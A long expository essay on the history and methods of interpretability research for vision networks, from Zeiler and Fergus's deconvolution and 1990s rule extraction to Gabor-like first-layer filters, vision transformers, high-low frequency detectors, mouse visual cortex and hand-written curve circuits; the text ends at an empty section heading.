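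Zeiler and Fergus's method runs a network backwards from one unit to the pixels. The program feeds in a photograph, picks a unit and sets every other unit in its layer to zero. To undo any pooling, it returns each value to the position that supplied the maximum. It then removes negative values, applies the layer's filters in flipped form, and repeats these steps down to the image. The resulting picture shows what pattern in the photograph made the unit respond. Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine photographs that excited each unit most. One fifth-layer unit responded to nine photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the pictures showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

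When they applied this to the 2012 design, they found two faults in the early layers. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer contained artifacts that they traced to the first layer's stride, the distance a filter moves between positions, which was four pixels. At that stride, stripes that repeat every five pixels look the same as stripes that repeat every 20, so later layers can't distinguish them. A stride of two pixels keeps them distinct.

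Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and reduced the stride to two. This lowered the top-5 error on the contest's 50,000 validation images from 18.1%, for their copy of the 2012 network, to 16.5%. Averaging the predictions of several revised networks gave an error of 14.8% on the test images, compared with 15.3% for the 2012 winner.

The changes to filter size and stride may not explain all of the improvement. The revised network also had more connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers, where the original design had left some out to split the work between two graphics processors. The shorter stride also meant that the first layer applied its filters at about four times as many positions in the image. Enlarging the three middle layers lowered the error by another half a point, so extra capacity can help by itself. Zeiler and Fergus don't report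 a test that changes only the filter size and stride.

Still, Zeiler and Fergus could recognize both faults because people already had a theory of what first-layer filters should do. Anyone who had designed a bank of Gabor filters would have spread the wavelengths evenly, and the sampling problem is a standard one in signal processing. They had no such theory for the fifth layer, and they report no comparable correction there. They also could not repair the faulty part in place, so they changed the design and trained a new network, which took about 12 days.

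Older part-based vision models often explicitly matched the eyes in one face with the eyes in another. A neural network has no step for this, so Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether theirs did it implicitly. They covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the network's internal activity changed, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random patches. By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the network had something like a representation of parts partway through.

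They also slid a grey square across test images to see when the answer changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the answer to "tennis ball". In another picture, the strongest fifth-layer response was to the writing on a car, but the answer depended most on the wheel. So a unit's strong response did not by itself show that the network relied on that unit.

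### Neural network researchers had already begun

Researchers were trying to interpret trained networks before SIFT existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces these attempts to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that units in a trained network could encode recognizable features of concepts. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman plotted how the internal state of a recurrent network, which carries information from one input to the next, changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

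During the 1990s several researchers tried to extract explicit rules from trained networks. Giles, Omlin and their colleagues worked on recurrent networks trained to accept or reject strings of symbols. For example, a network might learn to accept strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. Its internal state is a list of numbers, and the researcher divides the range of each number into a few intervals, so that every state falls into a box. The researcher then feeds in strings, records which box each 0 or 1 leads to, and merges boxes that behave alike. If the extraction works, two states remain, "even so far" and "odd so far", and the network switches between them when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

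This is a complete, readable algorithm, and Barez and colleagues think recent work on circuits in language models resembles it. But the number of possible boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. Three intervals for each of ten units give 59,049 boxes, and the last hidden layers of the 2012 network had 4,096 units each. Other researchers did not look inside the network. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a method that uses a network to label many examples, then fits a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to those labels.

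Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal took the next important step. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used gradient ascent to find the input that most excites a chosen unit. They wanted to compare what different networks had learned, which error rates alone did not show, and they likened the method to neuroscientists' studies of single neurons. They do not mention vision researchers' objections, and they cite neither SIFT nor HOG.

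One of their results shows why they wanted to see past the first layer. A network trained on small patches of natural images had first-layer filters that looked poor, and they write that they might have dismissed the network for this, but its second layer contained Gabor-like features. The method also had limits. Nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern on patches of 12 by 12 pixels, but not on patches of 20 by 20.

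Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford acknowledge that they took their method for picturing a whole class from this work. They also showed that running a network backwards, as Zeiler and Fergus did, is nearly the same as computing a gradient by backpropagation, differing only in how it treats the step that removes negative values. So the vision researchers of 2013 largely used tools from neural network research to answer the questions they brought about parts, locations and frequencies.

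### The word "mechanistic"

Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that now gets the most attention, has even less connection to feature design. Chris Olah, who had worked on visualizing networks at Google, coined the term. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to a series of posts about vision networks that he and others at OpenAI began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. After members of the team moved to Anthropic, they defined the aim as reverse engineering, comparable to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

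Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in interpretability research. In the strictest sense, the research must identify causes inside the network that lead from input to output. Their example is a language model that continues "ABABA" with "B" because one component finds an earlier "A" and another picks up what followed it. A looser sense covers any study of a network's weights or activity. The other two senses are social. The word can refer to work by one community, whatever its methods, or to interpretability research in general.

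The social meanings arose because that community moved into language models in 2021, where language researchers had been doing similar work since about 2016. These researchers had used probes, examined single neurons and, since 2018, held a popular workshop on the subject. They complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods, a dispute that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a similar, earlier overlap between research on explaining single outputs and research on internal units, which began at about the same time, though the first received more attention for years.

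*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents a more gradual history, in which the field grew out of earlier efforts to make networks transparent. The ideas may have developed that way, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence about who read whose work makes it doubtful that the people were connected in the same way. If two groups studying the same language models could arrive at similar methods with so little contact, the similar aims of feature designers and circuit researchers are weak evidence that one group influenced the other.

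### Statisticians, users and funders

Statisticians also argued about opaque models. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman criticized colleagues for favoring simple models of how data arise over algorithms that predict better. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He still tried to explain forests. To measure how much a forest relied on one variable, he shuffled that variable's values among the cases and checked how much worse the predictions became.

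In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton objected that people used the word "interpretable" for several different things. He also questioned whether linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to compete with a deep network, and a weight on such a feature may mean little to anyone. For example, the 3,780 weights in Dalal and Triggs's pedestrian detector make sense only to someone who can picture a contrast-adjusted histogram of edges.

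In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be fully faithful, because a fully faithful explanation could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Her best-known example is a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of past offences. It predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 factors.

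Rudin's position is close to Yuille and Liu's, because she wants a model whose working parts a person can read. But her claim that this usually sacrifices little accuracy applies to data in which each variable already means something, such as a person's age. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so people must design meaningful features or a model must learn them in training. For images, Rudin and her colleagues trained networks to compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training set, which is one way to make a model's working parts readable without designing them by hand.

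The largest organized request for explainable models came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes an effort that began in May 2017 with 11 teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. The program was meant for users such as an analyst deciding whether to trust a flagged video or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. These users were supposed to be able to answer questions such as "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?", which are almost the same as the demands for predictable failure and repairable parts.

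The research began before DARPA's programme. Gunning and Aha cite existing work on visualizing layers and linking units to concepts as reasons to think the programme could succeed. The 2013 papers credit other funders. Zeiler and Fergus thank the National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research and the Sloan Foundation, and the Oxford group thanks the European Research Council for a grant called VisRec.

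The programme funded vision researchers to continue their work. Zhu led the team at the University of California, Los Angeles, which combined neural networks with and-or graphs. In these compositional models, "and" nodes split an object into parts and "or" nodes list alternative forms. Another team included MIT, where Torralba worked, and Georgia Tech, where Parikh worked. A third team tested its explanations on the pedestrian pictures that Dalal and Triggs had collected for HOG.

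DARPA's own findings were mixed. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by programme manager Turek, summarizes user studies with about 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong. In one project, checking whether a network had used the right evidence raised its accuracy at identifying bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%, contrary to the programme's starting assumption that accuracy and explainability tend to conflict.

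### Alchemy

LeCun saw the old hostility returning when Ali Rahimi called for a better understanding of machine learning in December 2017. Rahimi was accepting an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier, and he said in his speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". He granted that alchemy had produced useful things, including dyes and glass. But he wanted systems that affect health care and public debate to rest on verifiable knowledge, and he asked for simpler experiments and theorems.

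LeCun replied online that the charge was insulting and wrong. He pointed out that engineers had built steam engines before the theory of thermodynamics existed, and that a similar insistence on theory had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade.

Rahimi's complaint resembles the earlier argument over convexity more than the arguments for SIFT. One of his examples was a small network on which gradient descent got stuck, and few practitioners could explain why. He wanted to know why training works, whereas interpretability researchers at the time mostly studied what a trained network had learned, and a good answer to one question might not answer the other.

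### AI safety groups

AI safety researchers changed the size and direction of interpretability after it had begun. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many people joined the mechanistic interpretability community from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Charities associated with effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants. Until mid-2023 the community published mostly on blogs and forums, which helps explain why academics overlooked its work.

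*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from safety organizations such as Apollo Research, FAR AI and METR, as well as from AI companies and universities. One of the academics is David Bau, who did his doctorate with Torralba and was the lead author of *Network Dissection*. He is therefore a personal connection, though a slight one, between GIST and the current agenda. Barez and colleagues point out that the early work had nothing to do with safety, and say it remains unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that worry safety researchers most.

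### Speech

Speech researchers made no comparable move as a group. The nearest parallel is James Glass of MIT, who began working in the 1980s on a recognizer that measured phonetic cues within segments of speech. He later supervised and co-wrote studies of what networks for speech recognition and translation represent. Others examined learned audio filters, usually while testing whether a network could do without the mel filterbank. One likely reason for the difference is that speech engineers had given up on readable recognizers decades earlier, so they lost less when neural networks arrived.

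### How much continuity there was

Feature design did lead into interpretability research, but mostly in vision in the years after 2012. Rule extraction, the Montreal group's visualizations and Olah's circuits didn't depend on the feature designers and would probably have existed without them. It is harder to imagine the search for missing frequencies and matching dog eyes inside a network without people who had spent years choosing filters and parts themselves.

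## Edge detectors and Gabor-like filters in trained vision networks

The first layer is the easiest part of a vision network to inspect because each of its filters can be displayed as a small colour image. For example, a filter that covers 11 by 11 pixels in red, green and blue has 363 weights, which make up an 11 by 11 colour image. Filters in later layers take the outputs of other filters as input, so their weights don't correspond to colours.

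The best-known pictures of this kind show the 96 first-layer filters in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The filters include coloured blobs as well as Gabor-like stripes. The network ran on two graphics processors, with 48 of these filters on each. The filters on one processor mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to particular colours. This split appeared in every training run, regardless of the starting weights, although the colour filters were not always on the same processor.

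Krizhevsky and his colleagues attribute the split to the network's wiring, so its recurrence in every training run does not show that it is a property of photographs. Each processor's second-layer filters received input only from the first-layer filters on the same processor. A hardware decision therefore divided the filters into two groups, but nobody chose colour as the difference between them.

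### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Researchers at OpenAI later studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, and sorted all 1,056 units in its first five layers into families of similar features. In the first layer, about 44% of the 64 units are Gabor filters and about 42% respond to a contrast between two colours. These two kinds made up most of the first layer in every vision network they had examined. In InceptionV1, units of both kinds are messier than in most networks, perhaps because little of the training signal reached the early layers.

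The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs, one the negative of the other, and the second layer combines them. On a thin bright line, the filter [-1, 0, 1] gives 70, 0 and −70, and the network's nonlinear step turns the −70 into 0. The negative filter, [1, 0, -1], gives −70, 0 and 70, which become 0, 0 and 70. A second-layer unit that adds the two outputs gets 70, 0 and 70, so it responds to both sides of the line.

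This is the absolute-value operation that helped so much in LeCun's trials on Caltech-101. It is also roughly equivalent to squaring and adding two Gabor outputs, which engineers used to do by hand. "Complex cells" in the visual cortex also respond to an edge whichever side is darker. The second layer is arguably better evidence of rediscovery than the first, because the researchers could follow the weights and see that training had reproduced a step of the old method as well as its filters.

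In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond most strongly to a single longer line. Others respond to corners or tiny curves, which the weights build from short Gabor-like pieces. The fourth layer has units that detect triangles and small circles, along with some less expected ones, such as the fifteen described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. By the fifth layer, some units combine several cues to detect object boundaries.

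The researchers were surprised that families of units beyond the first layer also seemed to recur in other networks. This finding is less secure because they defined the families themselves, spent only a few minutes on some units, and considered many of the groupings convenient rather than real. They left open how far different networks share these later families.

### Measuring the resemblance

Curve fitting can measure how closely a filter resembles a Gabor function. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) did this in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* for a network with 11 convolutional layers. They trained it on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories.

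Each filter that Bertoni and colleagues fitted had 7 by 7 weights. The program adjusted a Gabor function's position (two numbers), its orientation, the width of its bell curve in two directions, and the frequency, phase and strength of its stripes to match the 49 weights as closely as possible. The researchers then computed the correlation between the fitted function and the actual weights, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion.

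The average correlation was 0.926, so the Gabor function accounts for roughly 86% (0.926 squared) of the variation among the weights of a typical filter. But this average covers only the 48 best-fitting filters out of 64, and some of the others had more complicated shapes. Bertoni and colleagues also don't report how well the procedure fits random weights. Without that comparison, 0.926 is less impressive than it looks, because a function with eight adjustable settings will match almost any 49 numbers to some extent. The Gabor function also isn't the only candidate, since *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) fits filters from another network with approximate derivatives of a bell curve.

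Bertoni and colleagues also placed a single 11 by 11 filter in front of these 64, so every image had to pass through it. During training it became nearly round, with a centre of one sign and a ring of the other. It had a correlation of 0.937 with a standard model of cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. A striped filter in that position would have kept some edges from reaching the rest of the network, which is probably why the filter became round. Without this extra stage, round and striped filters appeared together among the 64. Most convolutional networks have no such bottleneck and go straight to oriented filters, whereas in animals round receptive fields usually come first.

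Some networks trained on the same pictures hardly develop striped filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares an untrained network with networks trained on CIFAR-10 by four learning rules. The first-layer filters were patches of opposing colours without clear stripes. One score measured how strongly each filter concentrated on a single stripe width and direction. It averaged 1.99 after ordinary backpropagation and 1.73 for random weights, a small gap given standard deviations of about 0.5. Bertoni and colleagues had removed the colour from their pictures, which may explain part of the difference in results, but the networks also differed in other ways.

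### Vision transformers

Many current vision systems are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch embedding. Each number is a weighted sum of the pixels in the patch, so its weights form a filter, which is applied once per patch rather than slid across the image in small steps. Later layers can combine information from patches anywhere in the image.

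A 16 by 16 colour filter has 768 weights, compared with 27 for the 3 by 3 filters in many convolutional networks. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) points out that filters as small as 3 by 3 can learn only simple features such as lines and edges. Edge detectors are therefore unsurprising in 3 by 3 filters, but less so in 16 by 16 filters, which can represent many other patterns.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, shows the principal components of the model's patch filters, the few patterns that best summarize the whole set. It describes these components as plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch, but they don't establish what any individual filter looks like.

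The same paper also reports that the network rediscovered the two-dimensional layout of the image patches, which was not built into its design. The network learns a list of numbers for each position, and after training these lists were more alike for patches that were close together or in the same row or column. Versions in which people supplied the layout worked no better.

The patch filters also depend on training. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) notes that the filters of DINOv2 and DeiT III look qualitatively different. Both are vision transformers, but DINOv2 is trained without labels, while DeiT III is trained to classify images.

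Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, measured how transformers respond to stripes instead of looking at the weights. Their test images were themselves Gabor patterns, in 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe widths, or 720 in all. They recorded activity at nine depths in each network, mainly using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite that activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. For each feature they computed a selectivity score from its response r to each orientation θ:

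S = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

The formula treats each response as an arrow of length r pointing at the angle 2θ, adds the arrows, and divides the length of the sum by the total length of the arrows. It doubles the angle because stripes look the same after half a turn. Suppose a feature's responses at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 3, 1, 0 and 1. The two arrows of length 1 point in opposite directions and cancel. That leaves 3 out of a total of 5, so the score is 0.6. Scores range from 0 for a feature that responds equally to all orientations to 1 for a feature that responds to only one.

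Orientation-selective features appeared under all five training methods that Mohan and colleagues compared. They were about as sharply tuned as cells in the primary visual cortex, with responses typically falling to half their peak within 15 to 40 degrees of the preferred orientation. The training method mostly determined how far into the network orientation continued to shape activity. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting what comes next, the effect had collapsed a tenth of the way through the network. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, it lasted until about 60% of the way through. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it was still growing at the last layer. Within most model families, the effect changed with depth in nearly the same way in small and large models.

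So orientation selectivity also appears in a design without small sliding filters, which is better evidence that it recurs than another convolutional network would be. But the score is a poor measure of how much a feature's response depends on orientation, because Mohan and colleagues subtract each feature's lowest response before computing it. A feature whose responses range from 100 to 101 can therefore score as high as one whose responses range from 0 to 1.

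### Edges that depend on colour

A filter that looks like an edge detector may still miss many edges. Le and Kayal (2020) tested this in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* with the task of telling patches of random noise apart from small patches whose two halves had different random colours.

A single first-layer unit cannot distinguish edges from noise, because it computes only a weighted sum. In one colour, with brightness from 0 to 1, the average brightness of the left and right halves of these patches differs by at least 0.4 for an edge, in either direction, and by close to zero for noise. Any weighted sum puts the noise between the two kinds of edge, so no single threshold can separate them from it. With three colours, a rise in red can also cancel a fall in green. When Le and Kayal trained one unit, it was right 50.2% of the time after 1,000 updates, no better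 than guessing. A network with three units in a hidden layer reached 99.9%.

They then searched each layer of VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, for the unit that did best at each orientation, giving every unit its most favourable threshold. The best first-layer units were right about 56% of the time, and the best second-layer units 60% to 63%. The best third-layer units were right 87% to 98% of the time, although many units in that layer had no preferred orientation.

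This test was harsh because red, green and blue often brighten together in photographs, so a filter can find most edges without handling every combination of colours. The hand-designed filter [-1, 0, 1] fails for the same reason, since its output changes sign when the dark and bright sides swap. Le and Kayal's result therefore shows that the term "edge detector" overstates what both learned and designed filters do, but not that learned filters are worse.

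The dependence on colour affected recognition. A smaller VGG-style network recognized 82.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but only 32.7% of their negatives, which have the same edges with the colours inverted. Someone who concluded from the network's filters that it relied on edges would have expected a much smaller drop. Le and Kayal replaced the first layer with units that take the absolute value in each colour before adding, and the new network recognized 77.5% of ordinary pictures and 76.3% of negatives.

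### Edge detectors in a network that never saw an edge

A filter's appearance can be misleading about its function, and the clearest example is much older than the ImageNet result. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many neurons in the cat's visual cortex respond best to bars and edges of a particular orientation. Researchers generally assumed that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to infer shape from shading instead and got units that looked much like those neurons.

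Sejnowski and Lehky's network estimated how a surface curves from its shading. At any point, the directions in which a surface curves most and least are at right angles. A drinks can, for instance, curves around its side but not along its height. In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (1987), they describe generating 2,000 images of smooth, matte surfaces with different curvatures, positions and directions of light. They left out sharp boundaries so that shading was the only cue.

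The images went into 122 input units with fixed, round receptive fields modelled on cells in the retina. These fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units that represented the amount and direction of curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky trained the connections by backpropagation for about 40,000 presentations, after which the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. The network also worked on new images.

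Most of the hidden units developed oriented receptive fields, with bands of positive and negative weights like those of simple cells in the cortex. In tests with bars of light, they would have looked like bar or edge detectors, but their outgoing connections suggested that some mainly signalled the direction of greatest curvature and others whether the surface was convex or concave. A few units with round receptive fields seemed to compare the larger curvature with the smaller. The same three types appeared in many training runs that started from different random weights.

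On a smoothly shaded surface with pixels 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the three-weight filter [-1, 0, 1] gives 20, 20 and 20. It measures a change in brightness, which can come from the edge of an object or from the gentle curve of a ball. The weights alone don't show whether the rest of the system uses the filter to detect edges or curved surfaces.

Lehky and Sejnowski called the pattern of a unit's outgoing connections its projective field and argued that researchers need both this and the receptive field to work out what a neuron does. They suggested testing real cortical neurons with curved surfaces, but did not show that these neurons compute curvature. Their network was a very small model of vision, and they assumed that the light always came from above.

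They could interpret the outgoing connections because they had chosen the meaning of every output. In the 2012 ImageNet network, a first-layer filter feeds 128 filters in the second layer, and nobody chose what those mean. To find out what the first filter is for, a researcher has to trace its effects through the later layers.

Looking at the filters helps even less in explaining why they appear. They recur across so many networks that coincidence is implausible, but the training images, the architecture and the training task all affect the result, and a trained network combines their effects. Training on object recognition may not be necessary, since sparse coding produces similar filters without it.

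## Features in vision networks that no designer had proposed

Engineers had used oriented filters for decades before networks learned them, so anyone who found one in a trained network could recognize it at once. Later layers also contain features that nobody expected. The clearest example is a group of 15 units in the fourth layer of InceptionV1 that respond when an image has fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. The OpenAI researchers who found these units were confused by them and needed several kinds of test to work out what they did.

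### How researchers find out what a unit responds to

Feature visualization produces an image that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Erhan and colleagues used an early version in 2009. The program starts from random noise and uses backpropagation to find how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats. With the filter [-1, 0, 1] and three pixels of 50, for example, it would darken the left pixel to 0, brighten the right one to 255 and leave the middle one alone, because its weight is zero. Any pattern that emerges from the noise is there because it raised the response. To check for a second, unrelated trigger, the program can also produce several images at once, favoring differences among them.

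The finished image is an extreme case and may not look much like any photograph, so researchers also collect dataset examples, the photographs that activate the unit most. These can also mislead. Many of the photographs that most activated one curve detector in InceptionV1 showed clocks, and researchers needed further tests to establish that the unit was responding to curves.

Tuning curves, borrowed from neuroscience, distinguish between these possibilities. A program draws artificial images that differ in one property, such as the angle of a line, and plots the unit's response against that property. The method is precise, but it tests only the properties the researcher thought to vary.

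Network dissection, introduced in the 2017 paper of that name, automates the naming of units. Its designers assembled about 63,000 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, parts of objects and whole objects, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, the program finds a response level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It marks the regions above that level in every image and compares them with the regions that people labelled for each concept:

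score = area in both regions / area in either region

If the unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the regions labelled "dog" cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04, a lenient threshold.

Network dissection can process thousands of units, but it can label them only with concepts from its list. One fifth-layer unit in InceptionV1 matched "cat" best, although it appears to respond to whiskers pointing left. The method is therefore good for counting units that match known concepts but poor for discovering new concepts.

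### Fine texture on one side, smooth texture on the other

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes how the OpenAI researchers tested the 15 units. Spatial frequency is how often light and dark alternate over a given distance, so fine texture has a high frequency and smooth texture a low one. Feature visualization always produced fine detail on one side and coarse, smooth patterns on the other, even when the program rewarded variety. The dataset examples were often sharp objects against blurred backgrounds, such as the mesh of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also included a music player's brushed metal case next to its shiny screen, which are parts of the same object. The units therefore respond to a change in texture, whether or not it marks the edge of an object.

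To measure the tuning curves, the researchers drew images with a different frequency on each side, rotated them, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 units covered all 360 degrees.

The researchers then used the weights to find out how the network computes this response. Each detector could have combined earlier units that already detected a texture difference in one direction, or units that detected a kind of texture in any direction. The weights mostly supported the second explanation. The strongest inputs fell into two groups, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies. All the detectors used the same two groups and differed only in the spatial arrangement of their weights.

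A simplified version shows how this works. Let H be the amount of fine texture and L the amount of smooth texture, each measured from 0 to 1 on the left and right of a patch. A detector for fine texture on the left computes

max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)

The sum is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2 when the texture is fine on the left and smooth on the right. If the texture is the same on both sides, the terms cancel and the sum is 0. If the sides swap, the sum is −2, which the nonlinear step turns into 0. The detector responds to changes in texture the way [-1, 0, 1] responds to changes in brightness. The researchers noticed that the weights resembled the Sobel filter, a classic hand-designed edge detector.

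The researchers checked that the two groups were real by using a mathematical procedure that approximates the whole table of weights as two combinations of earlier units, each with its own spatial layout. When they fed plain textures into the network, one combination responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and orientation made little difference. InceptionV1 has a narrow connection between these layers that may have made the pattern unusually clean, but they found similar combinations in other networks, including some without such a connection.

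In the next layer, the detectors contribute mainly to units that respond to object boundaries. Of the 20 units with the strongest connections from them, eight help detect some kind of boundary. One responds to vertical boundaries by combining texture changes with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. It gets positive input both from detectors for fine texture on the left and from detectors for fine texture on the right, so it doesn't matter which side is finer. A unit can also use negative weights to count the absence of a boundary as evidence that a region is continuous.

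A camera focused on a nearby object often blurs the background, so a change in sharpness is a useful sign of where the object ends. The feature may therefore result as much from photography as from the shapes of objects. Besides InceptionV1, the researchers found similar families in AlexNet (the 2012 ImageNet network), InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, in each case about 30% of the way through the network. They also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places.

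Vision researchers had come close to proposing this detector. In 2004, Malik and two colleagues at Berkeley published a boundary detector that placed a disc on the image, divided the disc in half, and compared the brightness, colour and texture of the two halves. Its texture measure responded to many kinds of difference, whereas the units in InceptionV1 respond specifically to a difference in fineness. The idea that a change of texture can mark a boundary was already familiar, so the surprise was partly which texture difference mattered and partly that the network had a dedicated family of units for it.

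### A similar response in the mouse brain

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that if biologists found a feature in animals that researchers had first predicted from an artificial network, this would be extremely strong evidence that different vision systems learn the same features. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

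Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues found something similar in the mouse visual cortex (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They wanted to know how much an image can change while still exciting the same neuron, not to test this prediction, and they noticed the resemblance when they interpreted their results. The two groups were not entirely separate, since one of the paper's 31 authors, Sophia Sanborn, is among the people Olah and colleagues thank for discussing links with neuroscience.

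Ding and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, and used a microscope to record the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses to photographs not used in training was 0.71, after a correction for noise in the recordings.

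They then used feature visualization on this model of the mouse's neurons. For each neuron, the program produced the image that the model predicted would excite it most, then 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum. Photographs alone would have been a poor substitute, because only 0.006% of the more than 41 million crops that the researchers ran through the model reached the same level.

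For many neurons, one part of the 20 images stayed the same and another varied. The fixed part had to contain a particular pattern, while the varying part could be any piece of a particular texture. When the researchers showed the images to the same mice, the neurons' responses averaged 75% of the response to the single best image, below the predicted 85%. Images rebuilt from one fixed part and one textured part had 86% of the originals' effect, compared with 31% for images made by treating the whole area as texture.

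In about 77% of neurons, the textured part had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part. To test whether this difference helped neurons detect boundaries, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds, kept the outlines, and filled the bird and the background with different stripes. The model predicted that 99.1% of 1,200 neurons would respond most to a crop containing a boundary. The boundary that drew the strongest response was a change in frequency alone for 39.2%, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for most of the others. By contrast, 83.3% of simulated simple cells responded most to a single set of stripes.

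Andreas Tolias, who worked on the study, says in a University of Göttingen press release that these are the signals needed to separate an object from its background. The direct evidence for this is weaker than for the two-part structure, because the researchers ran the boundary tests only on the model, not on the mice. The match with InceptionV1 is also partial, since the mouse neurons require a specific pattern on one side, where the network's units seem to need only smooth texture. Still, mice don't learn to see from photographs with blurred backgrounds, so photography can't be the only reason for a response to changes in spatial frequency.

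### Curve detectors and the weights written by hand

Curve detectors were much less surprising. Neuroscientists had already reported curve-sensitive neurons in animals, and one can easily imagine building a curve from short edges. Olah and colleagues chose them as a test case because researchers disagreed about whether units beyond the first layer had clear meanings.

The main family consists of ten units in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, each responding to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a different orientation. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of these units had responded to them. The strongest responses came from images with clear curves in the right orientation. Weak responses were far more common, and many came from images he hadn't classed as curves. When he weighted each image by the strength of the response, curves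 and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Some of the other images contained faint curves he had missed.

A harder test of the explanation is to build the same detector without copying the trained weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this with a short program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units across five layers. In their design, Gabor filters feed units that detect short lines, which feed units that detect longer lines and small curves. The final curve detectors have positive weights for lines and small curves that lie along the larger curve, and negative weights for small curves that bend the opposite way. Rotating the design for one orientation gives the designs for the others, so a person has far fewer separate things to understand.

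The hand-written detectors responded much like the trained ones to drawn curves over a range of sizes and orientations, but they coped less well with changes of colour and texture. The researchers had found a way to detect curves that resembles the network's own, but their account left out some of what the trained units did. Olah and colleagues say they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

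This is close to the explanation a feature designer could give for SIFT. It includes a purpose, a sequence of steps and a reason for each group of weights. But the researchers spent months on the curve family, which they had expected to take a week.

### Objects that no label mentioned

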